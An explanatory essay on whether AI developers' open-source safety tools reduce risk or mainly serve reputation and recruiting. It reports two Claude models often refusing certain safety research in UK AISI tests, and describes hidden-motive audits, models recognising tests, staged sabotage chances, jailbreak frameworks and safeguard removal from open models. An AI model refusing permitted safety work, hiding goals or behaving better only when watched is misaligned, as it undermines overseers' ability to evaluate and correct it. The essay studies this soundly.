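# Open-source AI safety tools from AI developers: safety contribution or public relations?

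## What are open-source AI safety tools, and what is the dispute about?

Open-source AI safety tools are programs, AI models and test sets that anyone may download and whose stated purpose is to find, measure or prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems. Universities and nonprofits make some of them, but many come from the companies that build the AI systems. The community catalogue *awesome-safety-tools* lists contributions from Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Supporters say these releases let outsiders test and protect systems when they otherwise could not. Critics say the companies release the tools mainly to improve their reputation, attract recruits and gain political goodwill.

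Anthropic's release of "natural language autoencoders" on 7 May 2026 drew both responses. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. People can learn almost nothing from reading these numbers, so the new tool translates them into English. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method starts with three copies of the same model. Researchers take activations from the first copy, which they leave unchanged. They train the second to explain each activation in text, and the third to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards explanations that lead to a close match with the original, because the text must then have carried some information about it.

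Anthropic tried the method on a small Claude model that its researchers had given a hidden motive. An auditor using the tool identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time. Without it, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside models. Anthropic then published its training code and finished autoencoders for several models that anyone can download.

In instagraham's *Natural Language Autoencoders* thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter called the release "huge news" and listed the models it covered, which come from Alibaba, Google and Meta. Another objected that it covered only other companies' models. The objection has some force, because outsiders can now read the activations of Google's Gemma but cannot check what Anthropic says the same method found in Claude, including signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems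 in a popular coding benchmark. Sympathetic observers may be right that Anthropic released a working tool that most university groups would have struggled to build, and suspicious ones may also be right that it got headlines about reading its model's thoughts while keeping that model closed.

### The kinds of tool

Developers publish four main kinds of safety tool.

Automated behaviour tests put a model through staged situations to see whether it deceives its users, flatters them or helps with something harmful. In Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, an "auditor" model runs the conversation and a "judge" model scores it.

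Safety classifiers are models that check whether text going into or out of another AI system breaks a rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies whatever written policy its user supplies. Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian serve a similar purpose.

Interpretability resources help researchers see what happens inside a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a large set of these resources for the company's Gemma 3 models, from the smallest (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion). It includes sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into components that people can often name, such as one that responds to the language of online scams.

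Red-teaming frameworks, such as Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, simulate attacks on a model by automatically sending it large numbers of hostile prompts and recording which ones succeed. Garak probes for leaked data, misinformation and "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's restrictions.

The types of safety tool overlap. Anthropic uses its autoencoders, an interpretability resource, in the behaviour audits it runs before launching a model. Collections of test prompts also circulate separately, and people use them in both behaviour tests and attack frameworks.

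### Open source, open weights and "free"

A program is open source if its licence lets anyone use, inspect, change and redistribute the code. Most of what an AI model can do, however, depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A model is called open-weight if people can download its weights but the company keeps the training data and training code private. The *awesome-safety-tools* catalogue therefore lists gpt-oss-safeguard as "open-weight", although press coverage called it open source. Models released with their training data and code as well are rarer. The programmer Simon Willison singled out Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because it comes with its full training data, its training process and the intermediate versions saved during training.

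Someone who has a safety classifier's weights can run it on private data, attack it and retrain it. Without the training data, though, it is hard to tell which languages or kinds of abuse the classifier rarely saw, except by trial. Open weights in general help outside research a good deal. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of how hobbyists use open models, notes that access to weights allows stronger test attacks and more thorough interpretation. The study also takes up the term "open-washing", which Liesenfeld and colleagues use for branding a system as open source when it offers little real transparency or public benefit.

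Some tools are free but not open. Google's Content Safety API, which detects sexual abuse imagery, is a free service for registered users. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) report that vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API. The API lets outside software send requests to the company's models, so users don't get a copy of the classifier. There is an obvious case for that restriction, since offenders could study a copy too. The tool also seems to work. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be nearly twice as likely to be correct, and human reviewers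 would have far fewer innocent pictures to check.

Mixed cases cause more confusion. In July 2026 OpenAI published the code of Codex Security, a program that looks for security holes in software. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that the public code is a wrapper, and that the scanner that does the searching stayed in a limited test for approved customers. Anyone may read and modify the wrapper, but it finds nothing without OpenAI's approval.

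Even a fully open tool can be expensive to run. In an automated behaviour test with 200 scenarios of 20 exchanges each, the auditor model and the model under test each write 4,000 messages, and the judge model then reads 200 transcripts. If all three are commercial models, the tester pays their owners for every word. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes the same problem in programming tools, where users of open-source software must use an API to access the best models, which costs several times as much as a direct subscription.

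Interpretability tools need computing power. Anthropic's autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens (fragments of words) to explain a single activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens of output, and Anthropic calls the method impractical for reading long transcripts in full. A graduate student without a computing grant may therefore be unable to use the tool on anything large, even though the licence permits it.

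### Motive and effect

People who argue about these releases tend to mix up the question of why the company released the tool with the question of how much harm the release prevented, compared with what would have happened without it.

Evidence about motive comes from what companies say and from what they stand to gain. Anthropic said it published an earlier set of interpretability tools in the hope of making it easier for the wider community to study what goes on inside language models. Companies also know that outsiders rate their safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), part of a public report card on AI developers, records which of them have made model weights available. A company with a poor record elsewhere has more reason to seek this kind of credit, and recent events have added to the suspicion that companies do so. Axios'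 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

None of this is direct evidence of a tool's effect. That would require finding out who used the tool, what they would have used otherwise, and what changed as a result. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute treated the two questions separately when Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, asked him about gpt-oss-safeguard. He said that the release created a pleasant impression of giving to the community, and that it was probably useful to small firms that could not train such a model themselves.

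Motive and effect can combine in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| | The release reduces harm | The release changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Released mainly to reduce harm** | A safety team publishes its test for models that fake their results. Two rival developers run it, find the fault in their own models and fix it before launch. | Researchers spend a year on a tool for inspecting one family of models. By the time they publish, everyone has moved to a newer family, and nobody adapts the tool. |
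| **Released mainly for publicity** | A company rushes out a classifier the week before its chief executive testifies to legislators. Hundreds of small chatbot firms that had no filter install it, and it blocks encouragement of self-harm. | A company renames an old test set and announces it at a summit. Every current model already gets nearly full marks on it. |

The table simplifies in two ways. First, a release can also do harm, either by making a business overconfident in a weak filter or by helping attackers as well as defenders. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that publishing classifiers carries the second risk. Second, a company rarely has a single motive. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme, wrote the library at the centre of the earlier interpretability release. Their reasons for building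 it may differ from those of the executives who approved its publication or the staff who publicised it.

If a leaked memo proved that the company released the classifier in the lower left cell only to impress the legislators, the small firms' filters would still block the same messages. The inspection tool in the upper right cell would still have no users, even if there were proof that its developer had good intentions.

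Critics can fairly answer that motive shapes what a company chooses to release. A company that wants good publicity has little reason to publish a test that its own models fail, or to pay for maintenance once the news coverage ends. This suspicion is reasonable, and people can test it by checking whether the company's own models ever do badly on its published tests and whether anyone is still fixing faults in the software two years later. If the checks come out well, people may still doubt the company's motive, but that doubt is no longer much reason to distrust the tool.

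Another difficulty with arguing from self-interest is that almost anything a company does can serve its image. When Anthropic kept one of its models back from public release on safety grounds, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the decision served the company's "safety first" image and obstructed independent experts who wanted to validate its claims. She may well be right, but if releasing things and withholding them both improve a company's reputation, an observer cannot tell from the reputational benefit alone which choice did more for safety. Her complaint about validation is more useful because it concerns the decision's effect on outside scrutiny.

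How much a developer's motive matters also depends on who is asking. A business choosing a filter can test it and ignore the motive, but a legislator deciding whether to rely on a company's voluntary promises has to consider motive, because nobody can yet test whether the company will keep them.

### The parties

The developers who donate the tools are often also the subjects of the tests, and they decide what else to share. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list that circulated among safety researchers in 2024, includes deeper model access, published research, API credits, and mentoring among the things a developer can offer besides tools. At the time, it recorded only one outside researcher with deep access to Anthropic's models. Some critics of free tools are really objecting that a company provides them while withholding deeper access to its models, which people most want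 to examine.

Outside researchers at universities and nonprofits use and extend the tools. Many work through shared platforms such as Neuronpedia, an open-source site that hosts interpretability releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and academic groups. Anthropic helps fund the site, so the distinction between donor and independent user is not always clear. Government testers are a smaller group with more access and authority. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines advanced models, has used Petri.

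Businesses that build products on AI models want safety tools that work and that they can defend to a regulator. In 2024 Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, an industry and academic association, and received 110 responses. Respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. They distrusted existing benchmarks, and their top request was better safety tests, followed by automated red-teaming and better guardrails. The demand looks real, but Meta and IBM, which led the group that ran the survey, both give away safety classifiers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, presents the supporters' similar argument that developers increasingly need shared tools and safeguards to protect their users.

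The critics include security specialists who doubt that the tools work, researchers such as Khlaaf who want independent checks on company claims, and advocates of open source who think volunteers are giving to companies rather than the reverse. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that volunteers who contribute tests, tools and datasets believe they are building shared infrastructure, but much of the value goes to large firms whose own models stay closed.

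## How could giving away a safety tool reduce risk?

Supporters give five main reasons why these releases could make AI systems safer. Outsiders can inspect a free tool and correct its faults. Small developers get protection they could not build themselves. Testers who share a tool can compare their results. Researchers can stop repeating one another's work. Governments can test a model without relying on its developer's claims.

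### The Columbia Convening

The broadest statement of this case is *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. It came out of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The participants started from the view that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model inside it. A wrong answer that does little damage in a homework app could kill someone in a hospital. The people building the hospital's product know how doctors will use it, but the company that trained the model usually does not. The participants therefore wanted product builders to control their own tests and filters, which would also protect them when a supplier changed its model without warning.

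Cable and Black, who both worked on open-source security at the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), supported the argument with a comparison to computer security. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, they wrote that security specialists had argued for decades over free tools that help attackers as well as defenders. They reported a general consensus that defenders gain more from such tools than attackers do, partly because attackers will often get them anyway.

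The comparison with open-source software is a fair reason to expect some benefit, but faults in AI can be harder to fix. A programmer who finds a security hole in an open-source program can write a patch the same day. A small firm whose chatbot encourages self-harm has usually rented the model from a large company. The firm can add a filter or change supplier, but only the large company can retrain the model. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, whereas security specialists can usually agree on whether an intruder got in.

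Several of the report's 20 named authors worked for AI developers. Will Hawkins was at Google DeepMind, Joseph Spisak at Meta and Marie Pellat at Mistral. Yacine Jernite was at Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. All four employers benefit when businesses believe open models are safe to use. Spisak also led the AI Alliance survey that found strong demand for safety tools, so the survey and the report are not fully independent evidence. But another author, Heidy Khlaaf, has criticised Anthropic for obstructing outside checks.

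The report also frankly describes the tools' shortcomings, which makes it more credible, since most of its authors wanted to promote open tools. It found that developers kept building tools that duplicated one another and did not work together. Most methods for training a model to resist jailbreaks were research prototypes that a business could not simply install. Nobody had published an open benchmark for child safety. The report also cites research showing that many tools in a catalogue run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, relied on faulty or discredited ways of measuring fairness and explainability.

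### From a download to a safer system

A released safety tool reduces harm only if it works on the user's system, someone runs it, it finds a real fault, and someone fixes that fault. Even then, the release makes a difference only if no other tool would have led to the same repair.

Suppose a company publishes a test that checks whether customer-service chatbots reveal private information. The numbers below are invented.

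| What happens | Share of the previous group | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A developer downloads the test | | 1,000 |
| The developer gets it working and runs it | 10% | 100 |
| The test finds a real fault | 20% | 20 |
| The developer fixes the fault | 50% | 10 |
| The developer would not have managed with another tool | 40% | 4 |

The last row is 40% because 60% of the developers who fixed a fault would have found it another way. The calculation is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 4. The release would therefore make four chatbots safer, although the company could truthfully announce 1,000 downloads.

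Because the shares are multiplied together, an improvement at any step raises the result in proportion. If clearer instructions persuaded 30% of downloaders to run the test instead of 10%, the release would improve 12 chatbots. A good rival tool reduces the release's contribution. If 90% of those who fixed their chatbots could have used a rival tool instead, the release would account for only one improved chatbot.

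Fixing four chatbots may still be worthwhile. If one of them serves a bank with ten million customers, fixing it could matter more than fixing hundreds of others. The table also leaves out the harm of overconfidence in the 80 chatbots that passed, some of which may have had faults that the test missed.

### Inspecting and correcting the tool

Buyers of closed software mostly have to trust the seller. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes official guidance that agencies using open-source software "can directly assess code quality and security". Public code also lets users fix weaknesses they find without waiting for the owner.

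The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used Anthropic's Petri, in which an auditor model simulates everything around the model under test, including the user and the software it tries to operate. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that the auditor often did this badly, inventing suspiciously convenient software and returning results that looked obviously fake. This is a serious weakness because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

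The institute's researchers studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, exchanges information with the model behind it, and built a copy of that setup on top of Petri. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from each version of Petri, and asked which looked more like a test. It picked the one from the original Petri 74% of the time. The change only partly solved the problem, because the models could still distinguish the institute's staged chances for sabotage from ordinary work.

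That January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced changes aimed at the same weakness. Anthropic says a later add-on can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a real product uses. Anthropic's researchers may well have made these changes without the institute's work. But an outside user had diagnosed the problem and built a partial fix, which would have been much harder if Petri had been a closed service.

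Google's Perspective API, by contrast, is a free service that scores comments for toxicity. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* cites research showing that the API was stricter on German text than on other languages. Outsiders could measure the problem by sending in text and comparing the scores, but they could not change the service.

Inspection most often fails because nobody with the necessary skills examines the tool. AISI employs specialists who could take apart and rebuild a coding assistant, but few users could do the same. Safety classifiers are even harder to inspect without their training data. CISA's guidance tells agencies to treat "open source" AI differently from other open-source software, because its licences do not require enough transparency for users to judge whether the AI is trustworthy.

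### Protection for small developers

Releasing a safety tool probably helps most where a firm would otherwise have no protection. Few small firms can train their own classifier, and commercial safety services can be expensive. A classifier also takes fewer steps to use than a test, because once a developer has connected it, the system can block harmful messages without anyone studying a report and repairing the model.

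The nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) exists largely to serve such firms. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord helped found it, and it started in February 2025 with $28 million. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* is about a small team that uses Coop, the nonprofit's free program for reviewing and reporting harmful posts. ROOST's *Releasing and consuming open source* describes the reward for maintaining such software as the moment when a startup can report child abuse for the first time.

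ROOST's best figures come from Bluesky, a social network that runs ROOST's program Osprey on more than 45 million events a day. ROOST counted over 100,000 enforcement actions daily from the first set of automated rules. Osprey looks for abuse by the people and bots on a network, so it is not strictly an AI safety tool, but the figures show that a company can put donated safety software to heavy use. They don't measure how many of the actions were correct or indicate what Bluesky would have installed without Osprey.

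A free safety tool reduces risk only if whoever runs the model wants to use it. Cable and Black separate the harms that the person running a model intends, such as making fake nude images of someone, from those the person wants to avoid. A filter can do a lot to prevent the unwanted harms. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can switch off an external filter, and that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable the safeguards inside them. A free classifier might therefore protect the customers of a careless or overworked company, but it would do almost nothing to stop a criminal who runs a private copy of the model.

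Developers who want to use a safety tool most often give up before they get it running. Participants in the Columbia Convening named the lack of thorough guidance as a major obstacle to adoption. The filters also can't handle the content of many products. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* compares 20 filters, of which 13 worked only in English and only one could examine images. Image coverage has since improved. Mistral's Shieldstral, which ROOST added to its collection in 2026, handles both text and images. But a firm whose customers write in Swahili may still download several filters and find that none suits its product.

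### Comparing results and sharing the work

If two laboratories test their models with different programs, a difference in scores may come from the programs rather than the models. A shared tool removes that uncertainty. Souly and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 through the same scenarios and counted how often each mentioned that it might be in a test. Without extended reasoning, a pre-release version of Opus did so in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet in 26.5%. Those figures are comparable because the same team ran both models through the same program.

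However, the freedom to modify a tool makes results harder to compare. After AISI rebuilt part of Petri, researchers using the standard version could no longer assume that differences between their scores and AISI's came from the models. Open tools therefore need stable versions, and testers have to report which version they used. Agreement on categories of harm would also help. The Convening notes that researchers who want to combine collections of test prompts often have to do the extra work of relabeling them, because each collection categorizes harms differently.

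Shared tools should also save time. If ten research groups each needed three months to build a program that stages and scores conversations, one good public version could save almost 30 months of work in total. ROOST states that reducing duplication is one of its aims. The time saved reduces risk only if the groups use it well, so releasing such a program improves safety less directly than releasing a filter does.

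Having hundreds of free tools for checking AI systems has not stopped people from repeating work. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 such tools and interviewed 35 people who checked AI systems or built tools for doing so. Almost 78% of the tools were free and open source, yet the practitioners often adapted what they found or built their own from scratch. One journalist said that public templates for collecting data existed, but each project needed its own version and a great deal of effort to keep it working. Most of the collection dates from 2022, and much of it concerned fairness, so newer programs such as Petri may do better.

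Developers also duplicate one another's releases. Spisak and colleagues listed ten open-source guardrails in 2024, including products from Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Google. By late 2026 the ROOST collection had so many classifiers that the organisation published a guide to choosing among them. Competition may produce better filters, and a new filter can cover a language the others lack. But an eleventh filter for English text will rarely protect someone who could not have used one of the first ten. Most new classifiers are therefore weakest on the last row of the table.

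### Testing by governments

A government that depends on a developer's own safety report has little protection if that report is mistaken or misleading. With a free tool, its staff can choose the scenarios, run them and read the transcripts. Anthropic also argues that people can no longer examine every model by hand because there are too many possible behaviours to check. If so, governments will need automated tests, and building them from scratch would take time.

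AISI's work with Petri shows how much independence this can give. Its researchers cast three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The scoring model flagged some apparent sabotage, but every case in the sample that people reviewed was a false alarm. The institute found no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to help with certain safety research. A result like this earns no credit in the table above because nobody found a fault to fix. It is still useful for a government body to look for sabotage and report that it found none, as long as readers remember the researchers' warning that a model might misbehave only when it was confident it would not be caught.

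The institute still depended on the developers in some ways. It could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor throughout, so an Anthropic model tested Anthropic's models, including itself. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the work on the Claude models as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic", which had given the institute one of the models before its public release.

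Better evidence that government testing leads to repairs comes from work that relied on early access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that AISI and its US counterpart found safety problems in models, which the developers dealt with before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access to models and organisations allows closer scrutiny. A government can use a free test on any model it can reach through an ordinary API, but to find a fault in time to stop a launch, it needs the developer to hand over the model first. A company can donate a tool without agreeing to that. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the people companies let in are usually those willing to say nice things about the technology.

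### Whose idea of safety?

A popular tool can spread its maker's opinions about what counts as harm. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts unsafe text into 13 categories, including defamation, intellectual property and elections. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A developer who uses either tool's default settings accepts a company's decision about whether elections are a safety matter, perhaps without noticing. Meta's tool also helped determine how safe other developers' models appeared, because MLCommons, an industry consortium, used Llama Guard classifiers to score models in an early safety benchmark.

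Participants in the Columbia Convening shared this concern and acknowledged that existing lists of AI risks probably give too much weight to developers' views. Such lists focus mostly on people who use a chatbot or read what it writes. They focus less on people whom AI affects in other ways and whom even a perfect chatbot filter might not help, such as a family that loses its benefits after an automated assessment or civilians near a military target.

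Weedon (2025) raised a similar objection in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, which discusses a contest in which OpenAI offered $500,000 for new faults in its open-weight models. Weedon, who also took part in the Convening, welcomed the contest but noted that it favoured undiscovered problems, such as hidden motives in a model, over familiar ones, such as abuse imagery and harmful attachment to chatbots. Weedon argued that unless OpenAI explained what it did with the findings, outsiders could not tell whether the contest was real safety work or "accountability theater".

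Supporters reply that users can change an open tool or, with gpt-oss-safeguard, write their own policy. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* explains that ROOST makes tools and leaves each platform to set its own rules. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation, so that people will regard Petri's results as neutral. Petri's third version also separates the auditor from the model under test, which makes each easier to alter.

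This is a good reply for AISI, which had the staff to rebuild what it disliked. It is much weaker for a small developer that picked a free filter because nobody there knew how to build one. The Convening noted that fitting a filter to a new policy usually takes extra work and testing, with little clear guidance available. It proposed a "cookbook" to help developers choose policies and tools for their own product, language and legal system. It also wanted the communities that AI systems affect to help write the rules, but warned that without fair terms this help could become unpaid labour.

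## What does a company gain by giving a safety tool away?

A free safety tool mostly benefits other people, but its maker has to pay the engineers who write it. Companies gave away software long before chatbots existed, usually because they expected to gain from it. They could share development costs with outsiders, influence industry standards, increase demand for the products they sold, earn engineers' respect and hire some of those engineers.

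Meta has been open about expecting such gains from its AI models. On a call with investors, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that lower computing costs would benefit "everyone including us", that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that it "helps us recruit the best people at Meta" (Meta, 2024). The company still follows this strategy with some models. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported a new open-weight release in August and plans for more. Zuckerberg was talking about AI in general, and his reasons apply better to some safety tools than to others.

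### Shared costs, standards and complementary products

A company that builds advanced models needs safety tests whether or not it publishes them. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it would have had to pay for Petri or something like it anyway. To use invented figures, suppose a test program costs $2 million to build and another $200,000 to document and support for outside users. The company comes out ahead if outsiders' repairs and improvements save it more than $200,000, even if the savings fall far short of $2 million.

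Guizani, Castro-Guzman and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 17 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Spotify, about why companies take part in open source (*Rules of Engagement*, 2023). One interviewee said that a company's 20 engineers get further on a project when 80 engineers from four other companies are working on it too. Even competitors share the work on a hard technical problem they all face, then compete on the features they build around it. A test for deceptive behaviour is a good candidate for such sharing, because few customers choose a chatbot based on which program was used to test it.

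When Anthropic gave away an interpretability tool, it got people at four other organisations working on its method without having to employ them. The tool is a library that draws diagrams of some of the steps a model takes towards an answer (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, Anthropic also spent considerable time helping other groups understand the method and use it properly. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research then worked with Anthropic on a joint report about this kind of analysis.

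A company also gains if its software becomes the industry standard. When other firms build on the same software, their inventions fit into the company's own products with little extra work, as Zuckerberg told investors. A safety test may also give the company that wrote it an advantage if the test becomes popular. If a company has spent two years training its models not to flatter users, and its test gives flattery a lot of weight, its models will look good beside a rival's. This could happen without dishonesty, since people naturally write tests for the problems they have been working on.

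A complementary product is one that becomes more valuable when another product is cheap or free. Cheap printers, for example, increase demand for ink. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away a model that a company selling access to models would want to protect. VentureBeat quoted Zuckerberg as saying that Meta has unique data and product integrations, so sharing infrastructure such as its Llama models "doesn't reduce our main advantages".

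Safety classifiers fit this pattern. Suppose that 1,000 businesses want to build on a company's AI model, but 200 hold back because they are afraid of the answers their customers might get. If a free filter reassures 50 of them, and each then spends $20,000 a year on the model, the company takes in another $1 million a year. These numbers are invented too, but the AI Alliance survey found that the fear is real. Automated tests can also bring in some money when testers pay to use the developer's models as auditor and judge, though that income is probably trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

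A company that gives away a safety tool to share costs, set standards or sell complementary products needs people to use it. Outside developers won't help fix a tool they don't use, and businesses will soon lose confidence in a filter that lets abuse through. The company therefore has a selfish reason to make the tool work, at least on the problems that customers notice.

### Osborne's study of donated AI software

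The most detailed evidence about why companies give away AI software comes from *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Cailean Osborne, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied 43 AI projects that joined the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software, between May 2018 and October 2022. The donors ranged from startups to Meta, IBM and Samsung. They had typically made the code public already, and donating it gave the foundation control of the project.

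Osborne collected 40 of the presentations that donors gave when proposing their projects and 37 blog posts that followed the donations. He then sent a questionnaire to the people who maintained the software and received 16 responses, each about a different project. He also interviewed ten maintainers and two members of the foundation's staff. The questionnaire gave these results:

| Reason for donating the project | Respondents who called it important |
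|---|---|
| Attracting new contributors | 100% |
| Increasing adoption | 88% |
| Using the foundation's support services, such as marketing | 87% |
| Moving to open governance, in which no single company controls the project | 81% |
| Building the company's reputation | 75% |
| Speeding up development | 69% |
| Influencing industry standards | 63% |

The unanimous answer about contributors suggests that companies hope to share their costs. One maintainer expected to benefit from "a community helping us achieve our own goals". But a maintainer of Kedro, a data-science program from the consultancy McKinsey, had rejected outsiders' code because it was "not up to scratch". Another maintainer pointed out that a company has to spend time and money training outsiders before they become useful.

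Open governance partly serves the same purpose, because engineers don't like improving a competitor's property. A maintainer of Ludwig, a program that began at Uber, said people at other companies doubted that software started by Uber, Google or Facebook was fully open. A developer that wants rivals to accept its safety test faces the same suspicion. Anthropic said it handed Petri to Meridian Labs to keep the tool neutral.

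Some interviewees had a harsher explanation for Meta's donation of PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models. They thought Meta wanted to make it the standard and eliminate Google's competing program, TensorFlow. One said the move was "made to destroy TensorFlow". These interviewees maintained other projects, and nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire. Their remarks are therefore better evidence of how engineers regard large companies' gifts than of what Meta intended.

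Many respondents hoped that the Linux Foundation's famous name would make their own company more credible. Osborne found this motive especially strong among startups and firms not yet known for AI. OpenAI and Google don't need that help. The 75% result for reputation therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of AI companies give software away to look generous.

With only 16 respondents, one changed answer would move a result by about six percentage points. The people who replied may also have been unusually enthusiastic about donating, and Osborne acknowledges that companies may never disclose some of their strategic reasons. He was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation during the study, although a British public research council funded the research. He told interviewees it was independent, but some may still have been reluctant to criticise the foundation in front of him.

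The largest limitation is that Osborne studied general AI software, and only three of the 43 projects closely resemble safety tools. All three came from IBM, which donated programs for testing models against attacks, measuring their fairness and explaining their results. None of the maintainers he interviewed worked on them. Osborne expects reputation, adoption, lower costs and influence over standards to matter for releases of AI models too, but he says this is still speculation. Extending his findings to safety classifiers and alignment audits is also speculative.

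### Reputation among engineers

Guizani and colleagues sorted companies' motives into four groups: the founders' beliefs, reputation, business advantage and a wish to give back. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees talked about visibility, which is part of reputation. One compared publishing a company's internal software to giving conference talks, which the interviewee called "normal PR".

Engineers can judge public code for themselves, which makes it a more convincing advertisement than a press release. They can see how well the company writes software and how quickly it fixes faults. To earn their respect, the company has to keep working on the tool after the launch.

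The interviews also contain evidence of sincere motives. Several people at small companies said their founders simply believed in open source, and others described contributing as a duty to the projects they had relied on. But most of the interviewees ran open-source programmes or led companies built around open source, so they had reason to favour it. The researchers also hoped their findings would encourage more companies to take part. Like Osborne, they did not study safety tools specifically.

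### Recruiting

Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned attracting talent. One said that companies active in open source look like "a cooler place to work". Future employees also learn to use popular public software at no cost to the company. Another interviewee said that any engineer Google hires will already know Kubernetes, Google's widely used program for managing software across many computers. Employers can also see contributors' work before an interview. One interviewee said that people who had contributed to the company's tool were the first candidates to consider.

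Osborne lists recruiting employees among companies' incentives but gives no figure for it. The 100% figure in his questionnaire is about outside contributors, who may not want a job at the company.

Recruiting could be a stronger reason to give away safety tools than to give away other software. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, and many of them care whether an employer takes the risks seriously. A tool that the public has never heard of might therefore be worth its cost if it persuades a few of these researchers that the company does.

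Some direct evidence shows that AI companies have thought about openness in this way. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Elon Musk that the company could become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. The full message, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, adds that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for now "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) quoted the message in the main text of a post about its dispute with Musk, it ended the quotation just before those words. Sutskever was writing about science in general, years before OpenAI published its current safety tools, but his email shows that a founder could favour openness because it helped with hiring and expect to scale it back later.

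In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had published its interpretability research for three or four years although the work had no commercial use. He said interpretability was "often a draw" for people who joined Anthropic. He would ask new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic, and he said some of those companies then started their own interpretability teams.

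If Amodei is right, competition for researchers can reduce risk even when companies compete for selfish reasons. A rival that started a safety team only because it kept losing candidates would still have a team doing research. He acknowledged that Anthropic loses its advantage once others copy it, and said that some companies had acted to look responsible. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own company's influence, and he was describing published research more than downloadable tools. But it offers a plausible reason for a company to publish work that brings in no customers.

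The best figures come from the Anthropic Fellows programme, which pays people from outside the company to do safety research for four months. Both Petri and the circuit-tracing library came out of it. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time. If that share held for 200 people, about 70 would have joined.

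Other figures for the programme differ because they count job offers, which people can refuse. Anthropic wrote in a notice for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives 25 to 50% for previous cohorts.

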